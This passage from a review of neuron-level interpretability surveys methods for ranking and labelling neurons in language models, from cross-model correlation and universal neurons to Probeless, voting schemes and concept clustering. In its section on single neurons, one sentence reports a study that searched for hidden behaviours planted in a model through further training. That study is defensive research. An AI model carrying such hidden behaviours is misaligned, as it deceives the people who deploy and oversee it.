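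The rankings are less reliable as a guide to any particular property. In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues picked out the neuron that best identified words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 of the models, MaxCorr ranked this neuron in the top 40 of 500, and as high as 4th. But it ranked 140th in a French model and 119th in an Arabic one, so a researcher who inspected only the top 50 neurons of either model would have missed it. In both, it was barely better at the task than the second-best neuron. Several neurons seem to share the task in those two models, so no single one had a close match in the other models.

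### Labels for naming and control

The parenthesis result still involved labels. The rankings identify which neurons to look at but don't describe them, so Bau and colleagues visualised activations on sample sentences and described the patterns themselves. They left some of the 20 neurons under each ranking as "unknown". To check a description, they labelled the test text automatically with spaCy, which had learned from text that people had annotated.

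They then measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the label, usually with the F₁ score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The parenthesis neurons scored between 0.37 and 0.76. A tense neuron in one English–Arabic model scored 0.56. Its activation was positive on present-tense verbs such as *recognizes* and negative on past-tense verbs, including the irregular *held*, so it didn't rely on the ending *-ed* alone. It was also weakly positive on plural nouns such as *videos*, presumably because they end in *-s* like *recognizes*.

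The most practical experiment in the paper depended on labels from the start. Bau and colleagues tried to change a property of a translation, such as its tense from past to present, by changing the activations of a few neurons. To choose the neurons, they tagged the English sentences and their translations with spaCy, used another program to match the translated words to the English words, and tested how well each neuron in the encoder predicted the property in the translation. They did not use the MaxCorr ranking to choose the neurons.

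They then gave the chosen neuron a new activation on the word in question:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original property, μ₂ is its average for the target property, and β sets the size of the change. With β = −1, α equals μ₂, and a more negative β moves α past μ₂. For *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities*, the Spanish verb changed from *apoyó* (supported) to *apoyaba* (was supporting) and then to *apoya* (supports) as they increased the size of the change.

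| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67 percent |
| Present to past | 1 | 49 percent |
| Number | 5 | 37 percent |
| Gender | 5 | 21 percent |

The figures are the best that Bau and colleagues achieved in an English–Spanish model, and success means that spaCy found the desired property in the translated word. At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. In many of the failures, the translated word had no tense, so the intervention had removed the old tense without producing the new one. Changing more than five neurons didn't help with number or gender, and they suggest that the model spreads these properties more widely.

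Changing a neuron's activation and observing the effect on the translation gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model uses the neuron. But the neurons tested here had been chosen using labels, so the result doesn't show that agreement between models would have led to the same ones.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

The 18 translation models were trained on different data, and many had different target languages. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined how many neurons match when the models are much more alike. It compared five versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that had the same design and training text. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

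The neurons being compared are the internal units of a transformer's MLP blocks. Each layer has one MLP block, which processes each word separately after the layer has mixed in information from other words. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 of these neurons, so comparing one of the five models with the other four takes nearly 39 billion correlations, computed over 100 million tokens.

With so many candidates, some neurons will correlate well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline, in which they replaced the neurons of each layer in the other model with the same number of random mixtures of those neurons. If a layer held some information without concentrating it in single neurons, a random mixture would match about as well as a real neuron. Their score is the difference:

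excess correlation = average over models (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3 percent, qualified. The share was 4.16 percent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, another small language model. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five small GPT-2 models partway through training. In the latest versions they examined, 11.3 percent of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 percent with 0.5 and 2.4 percent with 0.6.

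The choice between MaxCorr and MinCorr matters little in this setting. When Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's best match in the most similar model with its best match in the least similar one, the two correlations differed by 0.049 on average, or 0.105 for universal neurons. The choice mattered more in Bau's experiment. For the English–Spanish model, the two rankings have the same top three neurons but share only seven of their top 20, perhaps because many of the other models were learning different tasks.

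Universal neurons are easier to interpret than most. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected them by hand and sorted them into a few families. Some respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the token after a comma, to the position in the text, or to medical writing. They interpreted other neurons by their effect on the next-token prediction, such as one that makes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, less likely. This method also avoids labels, because the tokens a neuron affects serve as its description, although a person still has to recognize that the numbers are years.

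Nandan and colleagues found that over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at a later point in training. They also report that switching off all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, which agrees with the ablations in translation models. Switching off all the other neurons had a minimal effect. This last result is hard to believe if it means that a model can lose 94 percent of its MLP neurons and work almost as before, and it would need confirmation on other models.

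### What agreement costs

Training replaces annotation as the main expense. The 18 translation models were small, and the five GPT-2 versions were already public, but few developers would train a large model several times just to compare its neurons. Bau and colleagues note that models from different stages of one training run can also be compared. This takes far less compute but gives weaker evidence, because those models share the same starting weights and a neuron may resemble its earlier version for that reason alone.

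A method based on agreement also misses what only one model has learned. The tense neuron in the English–Arabic model shows how much depends on the company a model keeps. These are its strongest correlations in the other models, ignoring the sign:

| Target language | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 |
| French | 0.69, 0.58, 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| Russian | 0.50, 0.39, 0.29 |
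| Chinese | 0.51, 0.30, 0.18 |
| English (auto-encoders) | 0.33, 0.19, 0.03 |

Chinese verbs usually don't mark tense, and an auto-encoder can copy a verb without analysing it. Compared with all 17 other models, the neuron would have a MaxCorr score of 0.69 and a MinCorr score of 0.03. Someone who had only the English–Arabic model and the three auto-encoders would have concluded that this neuron was unremarkable. The researcher no longer chooses a list of properties, but the choice of models still influences which properties rank highest.

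In safety research, the unusual neurons may be the ones that matter. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for hidden behaviours that someone had added to a model through further training. They searched for differences between each neuron in the altered model and the same neuron in the original. Ranking by agreement would have given a low rank to the neurons that differed.

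### Single neurons in 2026

By 2023, many interpretability researchers had stopped trying to interpret single neurons. A neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If so, matching neurons across models is a poor way to find concepts, and researchers should first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

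In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case for superposition. He treats each neuron as having two "neuron poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

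He attributes most of the apparent disorder to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it starts responding to new cases that resemble the old ones, and after a few steps the new cases may no longer resemble the first. One neuron first responded to the letters *iy*, then to *diy*, and then to *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. Someone who sees only the finished neuron would call *iy* and *do it yourself* unrelated.

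The 90 percent figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. He presents it as a rough indication from preliminary audits. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single meaning too loose and still considers several of the examples polysemantic. A loose definition is a serious problem because, with enough ingenuity, people can find a common theme in almost any list of words. Labels fixed in advance guard against this because nobody can adjust them after seeing the activations.

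Some commentators compare the 90 percent with a figure of 1.7 percent from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two are not directly comparable. The older figure is for a different model, GPT-2 XL, and uses a different measure. A closer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

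If that estimate is roughly right, agreement between models misses most of the neurons that people can interpret. In smaller GPT-2 models, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal. A possible reason is that models divide the same concepts among their neurons differently. Cammarata trained image models of many sizes and found that a small one may have a single neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. All of these are easy to name, but a neuron for one kind of car would correlate only moderately with the general car neuron. Different random seeds might have a similar effect on models of equal size.

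A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claims about neurons more formally. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron tested in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "places in America" would rule most of it out. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

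They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each token increased the model's loss, its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But they needed more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining one prediction of a large model may therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each has a clear description. In the Hindustan Times report, Nanda raises a related worry that neurons that look harmless individually could do something dangerous in combination.

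Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, study polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John. It makes the name *John* more likely in both cases, although the two topics are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

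That example shows a limit that applies to both probes and MaxCorr. A part-of-speech tag describes the input text, and a correlation between activations also depends only on which inputs make two neurons active, so neither would show that the two topics share a name.

The recent results are about MLP neurons and may not apply to the neurons in older rankings of transformers. The 9,984 BERT neurons that Durrani's team ranked were positions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between concepts. The argument is theoretical and based partly on small artificial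 networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, support the part about MLP neurons with experiments. They found that these neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Labels still have an advantage when the property is known beforehand. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text without using labelled examples. They read each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. The selected neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled text.

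## Ranking neurons by class averages, and judging rankings by vote

Finding neurons by looking for agreement between models requires no labels, but it does require training extra models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, kept the labels but dropped the probe. Their ranking method, Probeless, lets researchers distinguish the effort of labeling from the effort of training a classifier. They also found two faults in how researchers had tested neuron rankings.

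### Class averages

Probeless starts from labelled words, for example verbs marked as past or present. For each label z, it averages the activations of each neuron i over all words with that label. Write qᵢ(z) for this average. The neuron's score adds up the distances between its averages over all pairs of labels:

score(i) = Σ |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|

Suppose a model has three neurons whose averages for past and present verbs differ by 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The second neuron ranks first, followed by the third neuron and then the first. With three labels, such as first, second and third person, the score equals twice the difference between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 2 therefore ties with one with averages of 0, 1 and 2, although only the neuron with two zeros singles out one person.

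Probeless requires running the model on the text once, averaging and sorting. It has no penalties to tune, whereas Durrani's team needed an automatic search to set them for Linguistic Correlation Analysis. But it needs as many labels as a probe does, so it is no more useful than a probe for a language without a treebank. Antverg and Belinkov used labels from Universal Dependencies and dropped any attribute value that had fewer than 100 different words in some part of the data.

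They also found that, in a middle layer of multilingual BERT, 70 of the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French. Two random selections of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13. Labels in one language might therefore help to find neurons for a related language that has no labels, although Antverg and Belinkov did not test this.

### What an average hides

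The score does not adjust for how much a neuron's activation varies among words with the same label. Suppose one neuron averages 0 on present-tense verbs and 1.5 on past-tense verbs, but typically differs from these averages by 10. Another averages 0 and 0.3, and typically differs from them by only 0.05. Probeless ranks the first neuron higher, even though it barely separates the tenses and the second separates them almost perfectly. Probeless can also miss a useful neuron. If a neuron's activation is near 2 on half of the past-tense verbs, near −2 on the other half and near 0 on present-tense verbs, both averages are about 0, and so is the score.

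The usual remedy is the z-score, which subtracts a neuron's mean from each activation and divides the result by the neuron's standard deviation. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) ranked BERT's neurons using Linguistic Correlation Analysis with and without z-scores. The last layer supplied the fewest of the top part-of-speech neurons without z-scores, but was among the layers that supplied the most with them. Sajjad and colleagues also give a reason not to rescale when the aim is to find neurons that matter to the model, which is that a large variance may itself be a sign of importance, and rescaling erases it. Antverg and Belinkov ranked each layer separately, so only differences in spread within a layer could affect their results.

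### The Gaussian probe

Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless with a slightly modified Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which they call the linear method, and with the ranking from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020). The weights of a linear probe depend on the neurons' variance, the correlations between them and the penalties used in training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how well a probe performs with them. They picked the single best neuron, then the one that helped most in combination with it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would require training more than 37,000 probes.

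They avoided this by describing the representations for each label with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. It consists of an average for every neuron and a covariance for every pair of neurons. To get a probe for a few neurons, one deletes the entries for all the others, so a single round of fitting is enough. Bayes' rule then turns the curves into a prediction for a representation h:

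P(label v | h) = P(h | v) · P(v) / Σ P(h | v′) · P(v′)

The sum runs over all labels v′. Unlike Probeless, this method accounts for the spread of activations and for neurons that only repeat information from others. In 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed about 35 of BERT's neurons to capture most of what the layer encoded about an attribute such as tense or case. The method's main weakness is that real activations often don't follow a bell curve, in which case adding neurons can make the predictions worse.

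### Good probes with bad neurons

The common way to test a ranking was to give a probe only the top neurons and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov did this with two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, on nine languages, including Arabic, English, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. They studied 13 attributes in three of each model's twelve layers. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model. For each combination, they gave the linear and Gaussian probes the top neurons from each of the three rankings, the bottom neurons from each, and random neurons.

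In almost half of the combinations, the top neurons were always better than random ones, and random ones were better than the bottom ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, including most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. The Gaussian probe was less selective, meaning it was better at memorising which word has which label, and this helps with small fixed classes such as pronouns. In other combinations, the Gaussian probe failed to fit the activations, and was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label. The linear probe was then more accurate even with badly chosen neurons.

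A high accuracy can therefore come from a good probe or from a good ranking. A fair comparison of rankings keeps the probe the same and changes only the ranking used to select its neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

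### Encoded and used information

A neuron may carry information about tense that the later layers do not use. To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed some activations in one layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked the output word. They did not hide any words from the model, so it normally outputs the word it was given. The test therefore shows what the later layers use to reproduce a word, which may differ from what they use to predict a missing one.

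A change counted as a success if it altered the target attribute and left the rest of the word intact. For tense, changing *makes* to *made* is a success, but changing it to *make* or *prepared* is not. The outputs were new words without human labels, so the evaluation used spaCy to check them, which reduced the nine languages to English, Spanish and French.

Setting neurons to zero revealed little. In most cases, the researchers could switch off 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without affecting the output. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words such as *and*, or stray punctuation. Moving the activations towards another label worked better:

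new activation = old activation + α · (q(z′) − q(z))

Here z is the word's own label and z′ the desired one. The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and shrinks to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. Applying this to the 50 neurons that Probeless selected for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49 percent of the words, and 37 percent changed in the intended way. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed 1 percent of the words, none in the intended way.

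The table gives the success rates in percent for the last layer of multilingual BERT, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons changed is in brackets.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |
| English tense | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
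| Spanish tense | 31 (130) | 18 (70) | 33 (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |
| French number | 7 (110) | 11 (150) | 33 (120) |
| French tense | 14 (150) | 7 (110) | 15 (90) |
| French gender | 14 (170) | 6 (140) | 20 (60) |

Over all three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases. The Gaussian method did worst, although its probe was often the most accurate in the first experiment. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. The results were closer in XLM-R, where Probeless led in 11 cases and the linear method in 8, with 5 ties. For English tense in layer 7, the linear method reached 34 percent and Probeless only 9.

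Probeless also caused more unwanted changes than the competing methods. In the Spanish example, 12 percent of all words changed in some way other than gender alone. Antverg and Belinkov take this to mean that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model also uses for other attributes.

The test may favour Probeless, however. It moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference. With two labels, the top 50 Probeless neurons are the 50 with the largest differences, and the test multiplies the largest of these by the largest factors. Larger movements would produce more successes and more side effects, whether or not the model relies most on these neurons. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* observes that evaluation methods mostly resemble the method that found the neurons, and this test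 has a milder form of the same problem. The linear method had no such advantage, so its strong results in XLM-R are more convincing.

### Rankings as voters

Researchers have no ground truth for checking a ranking, since nobody can list the neurons that really represent the past tense. People can label words because they know what a past-tense verb is, but they have no independent knowledge of what a neuron does. Several different sets of neurons may also represent the same property.

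*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging neuron rankings by a vote across ranking methods, on the assumption that a neuron chosen by many methods is more likely to be correct. The paper first showed again that probe accuracy is a poor way to judge rankings. A probe using 100 random neurons from a BERT layer recognised parts of speech with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 95 to 98 percent for neurons chosen by the ranking methods.

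They compared six methods: Probeless, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the Gaussian method, Lasso, Ridge and IoU (intersection over union). Lasso and Ridge are linear probes; Lasso uses only the L1 penalty and Ridge only the L2. IoU counts a neuron as active on a word if its activation exceeds a threshold. It then divides the number of labelled words on which the neuron is active by the number of words that are labelled, activate the neuron, or both.

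Fan and colleagues scored each method against the others in two ways. AvgOverlap takes the top neurons of the tested method and of one other method, divides the number they share by the number in either list, and averages the result over all the other methods. NeuronVote gives more weight to high ranks. Suppose three methods vote on a fourth, and each names its top three neurons:

| | First | Second | Third |
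|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | neuron 5 | neuron 8 | neuron 2 |
| Voter 2 | neuron 8 | neuron 5 | neuron 9 |
| Voter 3 | neuron 8 | neuron 2 | neuron 7 |
| Tested method | neuron 8 | neuron 7 | neuron 9 |

If a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one, the voters give neuron 8 eight points, neuron 5 five and neuron 2 three. These three neurons make up the joint list. The tested method's list and the joint list contain five different neurons between them and share only neuron 8, so the method's NeuronVote score is 0.2. Its AvgOverlap is 0.4, because neurons 7 and 9 also count as matches with the voters that ranked them third.

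Fan and colleagues applied this to the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using tags for parts of speech, phrases and meaning. These are the average scores for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
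| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

They call Probeless the most consistent method. For parts of speech, it came first in eight of the nine layers tested, and it held up best in BERT's last layer, where the scores of Lasso and Linguistic Correlation Analysis dropped sharply. Only some pairs of methods shared over 60 percent of their top neurons, although in their summary they claim this of the methods in general. Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66 percent, and Linguistic Correlation Analysis and Lasso up to 64 percent. Ridge shared at most 29 percent with any other method.

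### When the voters share an error

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a better one. The agreement between Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis is stronger evidence, because Probeless trains no classifier.

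But all six methods use the same activations and the same labels. In the earlier example, where the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political also fits the label "politician". All six methods could rank that neuron first, so a unanimous vote could still be wrong. The methods also don't test whether the model uses a neuron, so their agreement wouldn't show whether it does.

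A low score is just as hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues used their framework to test a new method, MeanSelect, which divides the difference between averages by the neuron's range. This is close to the correction that Probeless lacks. MeanSelect scored lower than Probeless in all nine layers. The correction may do harm, or most of the voting methods may have the fault it corrects, and the vote can't distinguish between these explanations.

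Two methods can also select different neurons without either being wrong, if many neurons carry the same information. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict whether the model will answer a question falsely. They needed no annotators, because the question sets included correct answers and the model's answers could be labelled by a simple text comparison. A probe with an L1 penalty selected between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons, depending on the question set. Of the 22 neurons selected across the sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe did not select. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons, only three of the 22 reappeared.

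The selected neurons still predicted false answers, very well for biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance for questions from web searches. Switching off nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so only one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. There would have been almost no agreement in a vote between the selections made with the two penalties, even though the L1 selection was useful for prediction.

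### Rankings in later and larger models

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to recognise names in text, used Probeless to rank all neurons for place names, and deleted the top half to remove that concept. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F₁ score for recognising names fell from 0.94 to 0.03. After two more rounds of training, the score was back at 0.92, and the concept had moved to neurons in earlier layers. Further training may therefore make a ranking out of date.

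In DistilGPT2, deleting the top-ranked half of the neurons lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.39, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. If the ranking had found the most important neurons, deleting them should have lowered the score more than deleting random ones. One possible reason is that the ranking did not correct for spread. Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together, and Sajjad's team had found very high variance in the middle layers of the closely related GPT-2. Neurons with large activations may therefore have ranked above more informative ones.

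Some newer methods use the whole distribution of a neuron's activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) links a concept to a range of a neuron's activations rather than to the entire neuron, although the ranges for different concepts still partly overlap. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to particular languages. It selects a neuron only if its activations for different groups of languages overlap very little, so a large difference between averages is not enough if the spread is also large. The method needs almost no human labeling, because Wikipedia text already comes sorted by language.

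Intervention tests have become common in larger models. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that in a model with 458,752 neurons, disabling 1.1 percent of them, chosen for their role in grammar, changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed it in 3.6 percent. However, the measure counts any change in part of speech as a success. It does not check, as Antverg and Belinkov did, that the rest of the word was preserved, so general damage to the model would also raise the figure.

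*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether results depend on how researchers switch neurons off. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it compares setting activations to zero, replacing them with their average, and replacing them with their values on a contrasting input. With every technique, accuracy in each of the four domains tested fell more when the disabled neurons belonged to that domain than when they belonged to another.

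Recent work still shows a gap between encoded and used information. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks the same neurons twice, once by how much an activation reveals about the label and once by how much the model's prediction worsens without the neuron. The two rankings can differ because only the second involves changing the model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses interventions rather than votes to compare eight ways of scoring neurons. As a baseline, it shuffles neurons between the groups it has found, keeping each group's size and each neuron's frequency the same, so a scoring method has to beat groups that differ from its own only in which neurons are grouped together.

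## Clustering a model's word representations and labelling the clusters afterwards

All the rankings in Fan and colleagues' vote started from words that someone had already labelled. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead used an algorithm to sort BERT's representations into groups, and only then asked people what the words in each group had in common. They hoped to find categories that are missing from linguists' schemes and that a probe trained on those schemes therefore can't reveal.

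### Merging words into clusters

Agglomerative clustering starts with every occurrence of a word in a cluster of its own, and merges two clusters at a time until a chosen number remains. Ward's criterion determines which two to merge. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters, which is the sum of the squared distances between the words and their cluster's average. For clusters A and B, with n members each and averages m, the added spread is

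cost(A, B) = (n_A · n_B) / (n_A + n_B) · ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where ‖m_A − m_B‖ is the straight-line distance between the two averages. Suppose four words have representations of only one number each: *salmon* 1, *trout* 2, *leopard* 6 and *spider* 9.

| Step | Merger | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *salmon* with *trout* | 0.5 |
| 2 | *leopard* with *spider* | 4.5 |
| 3 | the two pairs | 36 |

After the first step, the fish have an average of 1.5. Adding *leopard* to them would add a penalty of 13.5, so it joins *spider* instead. If the algorithm stops at two clusters, it separates sea animals from land animals without any labels. The mergers also form a tree, in which two clusters that merge are siblings.

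Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's word representations, each made up of 768 numbers, separately for each layer. They chose 1,000 clusters by trial because two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results. They wanted to avoid many clusters with over 1,000 tokens, or many with fewer than five different words.

### The missing common words

The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of words. There are about 20 billion distances for 200,000 words, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory required at about 400 GB. Doubling the number of words would quadruple the memory.

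They started with 250,000 sentences of news from 2018, about 5 million tokens, and had to reduce this to about 210,000 tokens. They discarded closed-class words such as *the*, and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. The clusters therefore describe how BERT represents fairly rare words.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, measured the effect of a similar filter. They clustered representations from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and counted a part of speech as covered if at least 95 percent of the words in some cluster had that tag. Removing words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times reduced coverage from 55.6 to 28.9 percent of the tags. Someone who saw only the filtered clusters could easily underestimate how many parts of speech the model distinguishes.

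### Two questions per cluster

Annotation was expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues limited it to a random 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences its words came from. They first decided whether the cluster was meaningful. If so, they gave it one or more labels, either new ones or labels from a list that started empty and grew as they worked. If the cluster had a sibling, they also decided whether the two would make a meaningful group together, such as American and British rock bands combining into rock bands. A final step settled disagreements.

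| Question | Clusters judged | Answered yes | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster meaningful? | 279 | 243 (87.1 percent) | 91.7 percent | 0.61 |
| Is it meaningful with its sibling? | 187 | 142 (75.9 percent) | 82.1 percent | 0.64 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each said yes to a random 87 percent of the clusters, they would agree on about 77 percent of them by chance (0.87² + 0.13²). The observed agreement of 91.7 percent is therefore only about 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By a common convention, agreement counts as substantial when this figure is above 60 percent.

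These values probably overstate how much the annotators agreed with each other. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final answer instead of with the other two annotators, and that answer came from the same annotators' judgements. The figures also cover only the yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure whether annotators who agreed that a cluster was meaningful gave it the same name.

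The annotators produced 174 labels (an appendix gives 183). Of these, 152 concern meaning, 11 spelling and 10 word forms. The only syntactic label is for words that open a sentence. Rare words include many names, which may explain part of this imbalance. The annotators also had instructions to consider meaning before syntax.

### A million labelled words

Dalvi and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise the annotated clusters from BERT's representations, and ran it on 2 million more sentences. In a test, 75 percent of its assignments were correct. To raise accuracy, they kept only assignments with a predicted probability of at least 97 percent. The resulting dataset, BERT ConceptNet, has 997,195 labelled words.

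If all three annotators judged every cluster, they gave about 1,400 answers, or one for every 700 words in BERT ConceptNet, whereas the annotators of the Penn Treebank had to check every word. But BERT ConceptNet's labels show where BERT's representations place a word, and no one has confirmed that each word belongs there.

This matters when researchers use the dataset to study BERT. Using Linguistic Correlation Analysis, Dalvi and colleagues needed 74 neurons to identify the person label from an existing scheme, but only 19 to identify the Muslim-name label from BERT ConceptNet. They conclude that the dataset helps to find specialised neurons. But a linear classifier had assigned the BERT ConceptNet labels from BERT's own representations, so a linear probe was bound to predict them easily.

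### Comparison with existing schemes

To compare all 1,000 clusters of the last layer with existing schemes, Dalvi and colleagues tagged the news text automatically, mostly with taggers trained on human labels. They counted a cluster as a match if at least 90 percent of its tokens had the same tag.

| Scheme | Matching clusters (percent) |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 29.7 |
| Capitalisation | 22.9 |
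| Semantic tags | 9.6 |
| Supertags | 8.7 |
| Phrase types | 6.3 |
| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings | 3.9 |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5 |
| Shared letter sequences | 2.0 |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word categories | 1.5 |
| Suffixes | 0.5 |

Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share of matching clusters to 50 percent. A cluster of mixed verb forms, for example, matches "verb" but none of the narrower tags.

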